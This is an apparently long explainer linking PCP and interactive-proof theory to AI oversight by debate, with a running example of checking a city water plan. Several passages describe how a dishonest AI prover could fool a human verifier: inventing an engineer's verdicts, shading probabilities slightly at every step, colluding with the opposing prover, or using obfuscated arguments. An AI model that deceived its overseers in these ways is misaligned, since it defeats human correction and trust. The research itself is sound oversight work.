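In 1997 Johan Håstad reduced the number of bits to three. His verifier checks only whether the three bits have the right parity. For any fixed ε > 0, it can be designed to accept a correct proof of a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε, and any purported proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Because it may occasionally reject a correct proof, it lacks perfect completeness. The 1/2 could not be much lower for a test of this kind, because random bits have the right parity half the time.

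Håstad's encoding, the long code, has an entry for every yes-or-no function of the message. A three-bit message has 256 such functions, of which only eight are parities. The encoding stays a manageable length only because the prover applies it to very short pieces.

Irit Dinur published a much simpler proof of the PCP theorem in 2007. She started from a list of rules, each of which limits the values that two variables may take together. When no assignment of values satisfies every rule, the best assignment may still break only one rule among thousands. Her method, gap amplification, rewrites the list in rounds. Each round at least doubles the share of rules that any assignment must break, up to a fixed ceiling, while the list grows by no more than a constant factor. Six doublings would turn 1 broken rule in 1,024 into 1 in 16.

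Each round has three steps:

1. Treat the variables as points and the rules as lines between them. Add some lines so that the network becomes an expander, one in which short random walks spread out quickly.
2. Give each point a claimed value for every point within a few steps of it. Replace the old rules with new ones that compare the claims of points a short walk apart and check the old rules along the way. Many walks pass along any given line, so one broken rule spoils many new ones.
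3. Use a small inner proof to shrink the values back to their original size, since each point now carries a long list of claims.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so the final list is longer than the original by only a polynomial factor. A proof then gives a value for each variable, and the verifier picks a random rule and reads the two values it concerns. Like the earlier constructions, this one mechanically rewrites rules that someone has already listed in full.

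### A plan altered in one line

The first requirement Babai and colleagues set out for their method is that the theorem be fully formal. It has to include the definitions, notation and assumptions of its field, the axioms, the rules of inference, and even the procedures for parsing the text. They expected such statements to be long and ugly but easy for a computer to handle. An engineer who wanted a transparent proof that the water plan does no harm would first have to write out everything that counts as harm and how the waterworks responds to each step of the plan.

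The other requirement concerns the statement being proved. Their verifier runs too briefly to read a long statement in full, so it may accept a correct proof of a slightly different one. They call the altered theorem "irrelevant", but in the water plan the difference could leave the district without water. Suppose the prover writes a second plan in which step 811 shuts down pump B only after pump A is back in service. This plan is safe, so the prover can prove that it is safe and attach the proof to the original plan. The two plans differ in a single line, so a verifier that compares a few random lines will probably miss the difference.

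For this reason, Babai and colleagues require the statement to be encoded in an error-correcting code. Suppose the encodings of any two different messages differ in half of their positions, as in the parity table. If the plan on file is not the one the prover proved safe, comparing their encodings at ten random positions would miss the substitution with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

But someone has to encode the plan. If the engineer's computer does it, it has to read the whole plan once, though nobody has to understand or assess the steps. If the prover supplies the encoding, acceptance shows only that the encoded plan is safe. The city would then have to decode and carry out that plan, rather than a separate copy that the prover says is the same. The verifier in the PCP theorem avoids this problem by reading the entire claim and saving effort only on the proof.

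A submitted proof may also be accepted despite a few scattered errors. Babai and colleagues guarantee that if a proof has a noticeable chance of acceptance, the encoded statement has a correct proof once any stray errors in its encoding are corrected. A simple randomised procedure can recover that proof from the flawed one, digit by digit.

### Delegating a computation

The claim "this program, run on this input, produces that output" meets these conditions well. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* explains how a prover can support it with an encoded transcript of the run. The verifier needs the program, the claimed output, and either the input or a short fingerprint of it. It doesn't have to anticipate how the prover might cheat, because the program defines correct behaviour and any departure from it counts as an error. The survey contrasts this with spam detection, which requires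 reasoning about what bad behaviour looks like.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives the example of volunteers who lend their computers to science. A dishonest participant in SETI@home could report that a stretch of radio data contains no signs of extraterrestrial intelligence without analysing it. The suggested safeguard on the software platform behind such projects is to give each task to several users and assume that most of them answer correctly.

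A spot-checkable proof could replace that assumption, but only if the verifier knows the proof stays fixed. A prover that keeps the proof on its own machine and answers questions over a network can make up each entry after learning what the verifier wants to see. Babai and colleagues suggested cross-checking the answers with an isolated replica of the prover's program, as in the two-prover protocol.

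In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to keep a single prover from changing its proof once the verifier starts asking questions. He used a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and chose a kind for which nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. The prover divides the proof into blocks and computes their fingerprints, then the fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. It sends this last fingerprint to the verifier before the questions begin. When the prover later reveals a block, it also sends the neighbouring fingerprints along the path from that block to the last fingerprint, and the verifier recomputes the path. For a proof of about a billion blocks, the path has 30 levels.

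Using a fingerprint weakens the soundness guarantee. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two proofs with the same fingerprint and switch between them, so the guarantee covers only provers with realistic resources. Computer scientists call such systems arguments, to distinguish them from proofs whose soundness holds against any prover.

Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover applies a hash function to its commitment and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choices. The prover cannot choose convenient questions, because any change to the proof changes the questions unpredictably. Anyone can recompute the questions later, so one reader can pass the evidence to another, unlike the transcript of an ordinary interactive proof. Micali's security analysis assumes a hash function that behaves like a truly random one. Goldwasser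 and colleagues noted in 2008 that earlier work had made it highly questionable whether any actual function could behave this way.

They returned to interactive proofs, which are sound against provers of any power. In earlier protocols, an honest prover had to do an infeasible amount of work even for simple claims. Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of elementary operations arranged in layers. A sum-check reduces a claim about the output layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the verifier can examine itself. For a circuit with *S* operations and *d* layers on an input of length *n*, the prover's work is polynomial in *S*, while the verifier's time is roughly (*n* + *d*) times a power of log *S*. The verifier saves a lot of time when many operations can run in parallel, so that *d* is much smaller than *S*. The circuit must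 also have a short description, because the verifier does not have time to read all of it.

These methods were slow to reach practical use. In 2015 *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* reported tests on multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices. With a system called Pinocchio, the verifier needed about 10 milliseconds to check each multiplication. Doing the multiplication itself would have taken 103 milliseconds with the same exact arithmetic, or 3.5 with ordinary, less precise arithmetic. Even compared with the slower method, the verifier had to check thousands of multiplications before the time saved made up for the set-up time, and the prover did several orders of magnitude more work than the computation alone required. The survey called the systems of the time "basically toys" but expected real applications within a few years.

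Developers have since used such proofs on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger, that many independent computers maintain. Each computer normally re-runs every transaction. Services called validity rollups, such as Starknet, run large batches of transactions elsewhere and send Ethereum the resulting changes with a succinct proof, which is much shorter than the computation it covers. A small program on Ethereum checks the proof, so Ethereum's computers do not have to re-run the batch.

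The proof certifies that the new balances follow from the old ones under the rollup's program. If a bug in that program lets a thief withdraw other people's money, the theft is still a correct execution and its proof will pass. Babai and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 1991, writing that their method checks "the computation as specified by the User".

An AI company could use the same technique to prove that it ran a particular safety program on the water plan and that the program reported no harm. The city would then know that nobody had forged the report or skipped the run. But if the program assesses one step at a time, it will miss the conflict between steps 307 and 811, and the proof will be valid even though the report is wrong.

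## Black-box judgments, 1994–2025: why the theorems fail when a step cannot be written as a formula

A matrix multiplication or a blockchain program consists of steps that someone has written out in full. The city can ask an engineer for her opinion of a pump shutdown, but nobody, including the engineer, can write down the rule she uses to reach it.

### Judgment as an oracle

Complexity theorists represent such a source of answers as an oracle, which is a function from strings of *l* bits to yes or no. A computer with access to an oracle writes down a question and receives the answer in a single step. The function can be anything, including the solutions to a hard mathematical problem, a table of random bits or a person's opinions.

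*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this model to the oversight of AI systems. The computation is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle supplies human judgment and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. The provers consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, based on their training, while the verifier has to ask an actual person. The number of questions the verifier asks therefore measures how much human labour the check requires. Because human judgment is fuzzy, the model also covers oracles whose answers vary at random.

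A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, or black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativise, so both are false for computations that may consult an arbitrary black box.

Part of this result is older than the theorems. In 1986 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof. They conjectured that such claims also exist without an oracle. Three years later Fortnow and his co-authors disproved the conjecture with the method behind the sum-check protocol. Their proof could not relativise, because its conclusion is false relative to the 1986 oracle.

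### A question the engineer cannot answer

The sum-check protocol breaks at its last step. Suppose the formula includes the engineer's verdict on whether the pumping station is acceptable, which depends on two bits, *x*<sub>1</sub> for whether pump A is on and *x*<sub>2</sub> for whether pump B is on. In the last step, the verifier needs the verdict's value at two random numbers, say *x*<sub>1</sub> = 5 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 10. The engineer can't supply it, because she can only judge the station with each pump on or off.

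The value exists because exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with her verdicts on the four real cases. Its value at any other point is a weighted sum of those verdicts. The weight for each case is a product with one factor per pump, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> if the pump is on in that case and 1 − *x*<sub>*i*</sub> if it is off. In the field of 101 elements, the weights at (5, 10) are as follows.

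| Pump A | Pump B | Acceptable? | Weight at (5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 36 |
| off | on | 1 | 61 |
| on | off | 1 | 56 |
| on | on | 1 | 50 |

The three favourable verdicts give 61 + 56 + 50 = 167, which is 66 in this field. If she objected to running both pumps at once, perhaps because the main cannot take the pressure, the value would be 16. A verifier that has asked her about only the first three cases cannot tell whether the value is 66 or 16.

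Unless one of the random numbers is 0 or 1, every weight is nonzero and every verdict affects the result. If her opinion depended on twenty on-off features, the verifier would in general need all 1,048,576 verdicts to compute one value, and the protocol would save no work.

A prover that can predict all her verdicts could state the value, but the verifier would have to trust the prover. Another sum-check would not help, even though the value is a sum, because at the end the verifier would need the value of the same polynomial at a new random point.

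### Errors that an encoding cannot spread

The encoding behind the PCP theorem fails for a related reason. Its parity tables let a verifier test all of a plan's rules by reading two entries, but this works only because each rule is an equation in the plan's bits, and "the engineer finds this week acceptable" is not such an equation.

The prover could add one bit to each week's record that states her verdict, and encode it with the rest. The tests would then show that the tables encode a single message in which all 78 weekly verdicts are favourable, but not that she would give those verdicts. A message with one invented verdict can still obey every written rule and be encoded flawlessly. The verifier could recover the record of a random week and show it to her, but would have only a 1 in 78 chance of picking the week with the invented verdict.

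The prover has to encode everything a rule mentions, so the encoding makes a broken rule visible throughout the tables. It does not do this for a mismatch between the text and the engineer's opinion, because her opinion is not in the text.

### Two oracles that differ in one answer

The failure of these two methods leaves open whether another method might work. To rule that out, theorists compare two oracles, *f* and *f*′, that give the same answer to every question except one. They choose a claim that is true under *f* and false under *f*′. The argument then runs as follows:

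1. Under *f*, an honest prover persuades the verifier with high probability, as completeness requires.
2. Under *f*′, a cheating prover behaves exactly as the honest one would have behaved under *f*.
3. The verifier notices a difference only if it asks the one question on which the oracles disagree. If it rarely asks that question, it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) applies this to the claim that an oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions of length *n*. A computer with little memory can settle the claim by asking every question in turn and tracking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so the problem is in PSPACE relative to any oracle. But changing any single answer changes whether the claim is true.

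For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 questions. A verifier that asks 1,000 of them has, on average, less than a 0.1 percent chance of asking the one whose answer distinguishes the false claim from the true one. If it accepts the true claim with probability above 2/3, it typically accepts the false one with probability above 66 percent, although the definition allows at most 1/3.

So for large enough *n*, any given verifier is wrong about more than a third of all oracles. Chang and colleagues repeat the argument at a series of widely spaced lengths. The chance that a verifier is right about a random oracle at *i* of these lengths is at most (2/3)<sup>*i*</sup>, which tends to zero. Therefore IP differs from PSPACE with probability one if a fair coin decides each of the oracle's answers. The same holds for MIP and NEXP, so adding a second cooperating prover doesn't solve the problem.

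They also show that, for almost all oracles, some claims of the form "nothing of this kind exists" have no interactive proof. The claim "No week of this plan would strike the engineer as dangerous" has that form.

Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), constructs an oracle for which the PCP theorem fails. For any fixed power *k*, some problem in NP relative to this oracle has no proof that a verifier can check by reading *n*<sup>*k*</sup> bits, even if it may toss any polynomial number of coins. Without an oracle, by the PCP theorem, the verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits.

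Fortnow's hard claim is that the oracle accepts at least one string of a certain length. Suppose each string has 100 bits and describes a design, and the oracle accepts it if the engineer would approve the design. The prover can prove the claim by handing over an approved design, which the engineer reads in full. Now suppose the verifier may read only ten bits of a proof, however the prover encodes it, and may ask the engineer about up to 1,000 designs. Ten bits can take 1,024 values, so for any one set of coin tosses the verifier could ask about roughly a million of the 10<sup>30</sup> or so designs. For almost any approved design, the verifier would almost never show it to her, and so could not tell whether she approved of it.

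### As many questions as steps

These early results separate whole complexity classes. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, later prove that a verifier can save essentially nothing on some computations of *t* steps that consult a random oracle. For these computations, no probabilistically checkable proof lets the verifier run in time that grows more slowly than *t*. If the prover must also find a solution, the number of proof bits the verifier reads cannot grow more slowly than *t* either. Allowing several rounds of interaction changes neither limit.

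Chiesa and Liu were interested in cryptographic functions, which engineers often redesign to suit the available proof systems. Their results are strong evidence that engineers have to do this. An engineer can inspect a hash function and rewrite it, but has no comparable way to rewrite a colleague's judgment.

Their theorems concern proofs that are sound against any prover. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that a guarantee covering only provers with realistic resources, like Kilian's, is no easier to achieve. In the random oracle model (ROM), everyone can consult the same random function. For some *t*-step computations, the verifier must query this function on the order of *t* times, even if it can interact with the prover and run for much longer than *t* steps, and even if any cheating prover has limited computing power. The paper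 appeared at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in December 2025.

To cheat under *f*′, a prover has to produce the argument that an honest prover would have produced under *f*. A prover with unlimited computing power could always do so, but one with realistic resources might not be able to. Barbara and colleagues give a method that takes about as much work as being honest. The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program and passes it all the oracle's answers except one, which it reverses.

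Suppose a program asks the engineer about each of 1,024 steps and reports whether she objects to any. She would object to exactly one, but the cheat tells the honest program that she approves of it. A verifier that asks her about twenty random steps is no more likely to catch the lie than a judge who audits the plan at random.

Micali's non-interactive arguments do not contradict this theorem. His prover and verifier use a random oracle only to choose which parts of the proof to check, whereas the theorem applies when the computation itself queries the oracle.

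### What remains possible

Chang and colleagues describe a procedure that lets a verifier check a long computation in small pieces, whatever oracle the computation uses. The prover states what the computer's memory contained halfway through the run, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. The prover and verifier repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which the verifier checks itself, asking the oracle if necessary. For a computation of 1,024 steps, this takes ten coin tosses.

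If the claimed result is false, at least one half is wrong at every stage, so the verifier finds an error with probability at least 1/1,024. That probability is enough to prove any claim in PSPACE under a looser definition, which requires the verifier to accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half the time. The method has little practical use, because 99 percent confidence could take about 4,700 runs, more than the number of steps in the computation. In debate, a second prover with opposed interests replaces the coin and picks the half with the error.

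Fortnow also concludes that local checkability relativises if the checker has suitable access to the oracle. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani had argued in 1992 that it does not relativise, but their checker ran so briefly that it could not write out a long question for the oracle. Fortnow instead let the checker mark the beginning and end of a passage in the proof and have the oracle judge that passage. In the same way, the engineer can assess a passage that someone points out to her. Fortnow attributes the theorems' failure to their algebra.

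How the verifier consults the oracle can affect what a result means. Jutla, Patthak and Rudra, in *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, found that the gap-amplification part of the PCP theorem's proof does relativise. They traced this surprising result to how their verifier accessed the oracle.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

In June 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of Brown-Cohen's co-authors, concluded from these results that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety, because the verifiers are people, who can answer questions but do not supply a formula for their answers. He set out this rule in a series by the alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. By this rule, the sum-check protocol and the PCP theorem do not carry over to claims that rest on human judgment, but some protocols with competing provers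 do.

Irving calls this a heuristic, partly because he has no exact definition of a result that does not relativise. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which he would welcome because techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful.

The rule also applies only when something like a person does the checking. A stronger verifier can use other methods, and Irving's example is work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on "self-proving models". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* explains that they train a model to give both an answer and an interactive proof that the answer is correct, for computations that already have such proofs.

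Irving also considers the rule necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that all parties share represents the limits of human intuition but not of the machine's, so a protocol could relativise and still fail because the honest prover cannot find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

### Human judgment is not random

One objection is that the strongest of these theorems concern random oracles, whereas a person's answers follow patterns. Fortnow himself warns against concluding much from random oracles. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Chang and colleagues offered their theorem as a counterexample, since IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles but are equal without one.

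That warning is about drawing conclusions for computations that consult no oracle. An assessment that depends on the engineer's answers does consult one, so the results are more relevant to it. The argument from two oracles requires only two possible sets of opinions that differ in one decisive answer, and a verifier that cannot rule out either. It does not require the engineer to resemble a random function.

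Patterns in the engineer's judgments help when they let the verifier infer an answer without asking her. If she accepts a two-day shutdown, she would presumably accept a one-day shutdown under the same conditions, and a verifier that could rely on this would not need to ask about the shorter one. But the pattern must hold for the answer that decides the claim. A plan might contain a hundred routine shutdowns that she would approve, and a similar one in step 811 that she would reject because pump A is away for repair.

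One could also reply that a sensible assessment should not depend on a single answer, because people make mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* takes this approach and gives protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a few answers change. The example with 1,024 steps does not qualify, since a single objection changes its result.

### Oracles with more structure

Some oracles do allow short proofs. Fortnow shows that any oracle can be extended to one for which IP = PSPACE holds. The extended oracle answers the original questions and also gives the values, at other numbers, of the polynomial that matches those answers. If the engineer could reply "66" when asked about pumps at 5 and 10, the verifier could complete the sum-check protocol.

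This also defeats the argument from two oracles. Her two possible sets of opinions differ in only one of the four real cases, but the polynomials that extend them differ at every point where neither coordinate is 0, so a single random question would probably distinguish them.

In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner give an extreme example of how much one extra answer can help. They take a table of 2<sup>*m*</sup> random answers and add an entry containing the sum of all the answers. Finding the sum then takes one question instead of 2<sup>*m*</sup>.

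The main result of Chen and colleagues concerns an oracle that is a random polynomial of low degree. If hash functions of the kind Kilian used exist, then computations that consult this oracle have short arguments that are quick to check. The method combines any number of questions to the polynomial into a single one. Yet Chiesa and Liu had shown that the same kind of oracle does not allow efficient probabilistically checkable proofs. Chen and colleagues conclude that short arguments and probabilistically checkable proofs are less closely connected in the presence of an oracle than researchers had thought.

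Short arguments are also possible with a structured oracle that signs its answers, because a verifier can check a signature without asking the oracle again. The engineer could sign her verdicts to stop a prover from inventing them. But she would first have to give every verdict that the prover relies on, so the city would save nothing on the original assessment.

It is harder to see who could supply the polynomial values for a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that a standard procedure turns any database into a low-degree polynomial, so someone could do this with an archive of the engineer's past verdicts. The archive would help with step 811 only if she had already assessed that shutdown with pump A away. A model trained to predict her verdicts has a formula and could cover new cases, but the proof would then be about the model's verdicts, not hers.

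## Competing provers, 2018–2026: one disputed step settles the case

The halving procedure that Chang and colleagues described uses a coin flip to choose which half of a computation to examine, and it usually misses a lone error. In debate, a second prover makes the choice. This prover wins if the first one loses, and so has an incentive to pick the half that contains the error.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Their game has simple rules:

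1. Two provers, here Alice and Bob, see a question or a proposed action.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.

One prover's win is the other's loss. The proposal is to train the provers by self-play, which is how the program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

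Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before hearing that reply might have chosen wrongly. The debate should therefore end when one prover resigns because they see nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind.

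The two provers follow a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, so they never list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If both play well, they leave out only branches that would not have helped them. For this to work, a prover must be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. In human debating contests, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

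### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Shamir's formulas alternate "there is" and "for every", so they describe a game between two players. In a debate, the provers play this game. Suppose Alice claims there is a pump the city can overhaul in spring so that, whichever valve fails in summer, some route will keep the district supplied. Alice names a pump, Bob names a valve, Alice names a route, and the engineer decides whether that one arrangement is acceptable.

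If the claim is true, Alice can choose a pump and then answer any valve Bob picks with a route that works. If it is false, Bob can answer any pump she chooses with a valve for which no route works. With 10 pumps, 50 valves and 20 routes, there are 10,000 possible arrangements, but the engineer assesses only one.

The number of statements determines how hard a question the judge can settle. A polynomial-time judge who hears no statements can settle only problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. With one statement from Alice, the judge can check a written proof and so settle problems in NP. Each further statement allows another "for every" or "there is" in the question. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

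The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula, with polynomially many alternations and a final condition that is quick to check. Alice chooses a value for each "there is", Bob chooses one for each "for every", and the judge checks the final condition. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win by trying every line of play, one at a time, and reusing the same memory.

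This argument still works with an oracle. The judge evaluates the final condition only for the moves the provers made, such as a particular pump, valve and route. If the condition includes a question for the engineer, the judge asks her. Nobody needs to know what she would say about a pump in state 5, which is the requirement that makes proofs with a single prover fail.

A problem whose solution involves an oracle can still become a formula of the right kind. The claim "the computer gets from this memory state to that one in 1,024 steps" means that there is a midpoint state such that, for each half of the run, the computer gets from the half's first state to its last in 512 steps. Ten such divisions leave a single step, which the judge can check with at most one question to the oracle. So DEBATE = PSPACE holds for every oracle, while IP = PSPACE fails for almost all of them.

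A protocol with competing provers does not necessarily relativise. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, to reduce the number of rounds, Feige and Kilian used algebraic techniques that do not relativise.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate halving with a claim about the number of primes up to some limit. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob points to the half where her count is wrong.

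| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 up | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 below 12, 2 from 12 up | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 below 14, 1 from 14 up | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the previous claim, and then that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have pointed to whichever half included it. If she had told the truth, her count for every half he pointed to would have been correct.

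Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for a range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers. But to play well, both provers need the correct counts for ranges far too large for any computer to search. The 2018 theorem allows this because it places no limit on the provers' computing power.

### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This follows from arithmetic in the prime game, but they treat it as an empirical question for debates in ordinary language, and they call the results from complexity theory only analogies.

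Several things could make it false. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so an honest prover may be unable to talk a judge out of a mistaken belief. A short debate may also rest on a premise that both provers know to be true but the judge rejects. The provers must also be unable to falsify what they show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that two provers cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The water plan is safer in this respect because the engineer can look up any line a prover quotes.

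"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports a test on handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time when the competing programs chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

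The two tasks are not quite equivalent, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone but between only two in the debate. However, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any succeeded.

In those debates, the liar had to name its digit at the start, which made it easier to beat. When it didn't have to name one and could win with any wrong guess by the judge, the honest side's share of wins fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

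### Cross-examination

Arguments in words give a liar more room to change the story. Suppose Alice says that pump A will return from the manufacturer "in the autumn". If Bob objects that pump A may not be back before pump B is shut down, she can say she meant early September, before the shutdown. If he objects that the manufacturer needs more time than that, she can say she meant late November. Each defence works alone, but no single date supports both, and a judge who follows only one line of the debate may never notice.

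In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination as a remedy. It lets Bob question a separate copy of Alice that has not seen the debate since she made her claim. When he asks the copy for the date, it can't tell whether he will attack the shutdown or the schedule, so it can't choose the more convenient answer.

If the copies always give the same date, Bob knows which half of the argument is false and attacks that half. If they give different dates, he shows the judge the contradiction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that with a language model, one can run several copies or query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

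It does no harm if Alice's copies agree on their answers in advance, because a complete list of agreed answers is the commitment Bob needs. The two-prover proofs of 1990 obtained a fixed table in the same way. Cross-examination likewise raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Alice can now defend a transcript far too long for anyone to read, because the judge sees only a few entries and her copies cannot adjust the rest.

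The proofs of 1990 were sound even if both provers were on the same side, but a debate needs at least one prover who will expose a lie. If Alice and Bob both want the water plan to pass, Bob can keep quiet about its faults, and the judge won't learn about them.

### Limiting the honest provers' work

We can infer little about real AI systems from a theorem about provers with unlimited computing power. If an honest prover needed exponential time to refute a lie, a system trained by debate might win by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit the honest prover's computation in what they call doubly-efficient debate.

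Their definition specifies an honest program for each prover, a bound on how long these programs run, a bound on the verifier's running time, and a number *q* of questions that the verifier may put to the oracle. It also sets two probabilities, *c* and *s*, with *c* above 1/2 and *s* below it:

- If the claim is true and Alice follows her honest program, the verifier accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
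- If the claim is false and Bob follows his honest program, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest prover may have unlimited computing time. The honest programs must finish in polynomial time, the verifier's time may grow only in proportion to the length of an oracle question, and *q* should ideally be a constant. Under these conditions, the honest side can win without doing much more work than the original problem requires.

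Brown-Cohen and colleagues first prove this for a judge whose answers never vary. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any computation that takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, even if it consults an oracle. The honest provers do on the order of *T* log *T* work, while the verifier does on the order of *S* log *T* work and asks the oracle a constant number of questions.

The protocol is the halving procedure, with Bob in place of the coin. For a computation of about a million steps, the verifier reads some 20 memory states and checks one step. Alice runs the computation once. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, but each stretch is half as long as the last, so in total he runs about twice as many steps as the computation has.

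With cross-examination, the verifier no longer has to read whole memory states. Alice writes the full transcript, and Bob gives the position of one wrong step along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads those entries and checks that step, asking the oracle at most once. Its work is on the order of *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of an oracle question. If Alice's final answer is false, her transcript contains at least one step that does not follow from the entries it uses, so an honest Bob always has a step to point to.

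People are involved only during training, when they rule on disputed steps. After training, a copy of Bob still looks for mistakes, but the system accepts Alice's answer if Bob raises no objection.

### When the judge's answers vary

A real engineer may approve a step on Monday and object to it on Friday, and two engineers may disagree. The protocol for noisy judgments therefore works with the probability that a person would say yes. For each step of the computation:

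1. Alice states this probability.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number from the total.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the transcript records "yes". Otherwise it records "no".
4. Bob either lets the entry stand or stops the debate and disputes the probability.

For example, if Alice states 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.6 and 0.9, the total of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and the entry is "yes". The result is random as long as at least one prover chooses their number at random, so neither can control it alone. If Bob disputes a step, the verifier puts that question to many people and rules against Alice if the share who say yes is too far from her figure. If he never objects, the last entry in the transcript decides the case.

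Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and deciding whether a study has one takes judgment. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of raters would see such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, only that study goes to the raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who see one is close enough to three-quarters.

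But small errors in the probabilities can add up. One program asks the engineer about each of 1,024 steps and approves the plan only if she never objects. If she independently approves each step with probability 99.9 percent, the plan passes about 36 percent of the time. If Alice reports 99.99 percent for every step instead, it passes about 90 percent of the time. Her lie is equally small at every step, so the verifier would need thousands of answers about any one step to tell the two figures apart.

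The theorem excludes such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the result can change when the answers change slightly. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by less than *K*ε. A program that picks one step at random and reports the engineer's opinion of it has a *K* of about 1. For the program that approves the plan only if she approves every step, *K* must exceed 600 to cover the example above, and the required *K* approaches 1,024 as her approval of each step becomes certain.

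Under this condition, the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. People must answer on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup> questions, so debate saves human labour only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 32 for 1,024 steps. For the program that looks for any objection, asking the engineer about every step would take fewer questions than debate.

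Even with *K* = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it is far too high for a panel of engineers. A practical version would need a much looser test than the one in the proof.

### An argument that people could check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover problems where Alice has to find the solution herself. She might propose a plan and write an argument that it will work, and the two provers then debate whether each line of the argument is correct. The guarantee requires that a person with enough time and patience could go through the whole argument step by step and reach the right conclusion.

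An engineer might need years to check every line of the argument about the water plan, but with debate the engineer could check only one disputed line. If no such argument exists, though, debate cannot supply one. A system might use patterns in thousands of other plans to predict correctly that a plan is safe, yet be unable to explain why in steps that an engineer could assess.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may perform computations that have no transcript short enough for people to verify. The 2018 version of debate can handle exponentially long arguments, but only if the honest prover can always find the flaw. Obfuscated arguments break that assumption because their flaws are too hard to locate.

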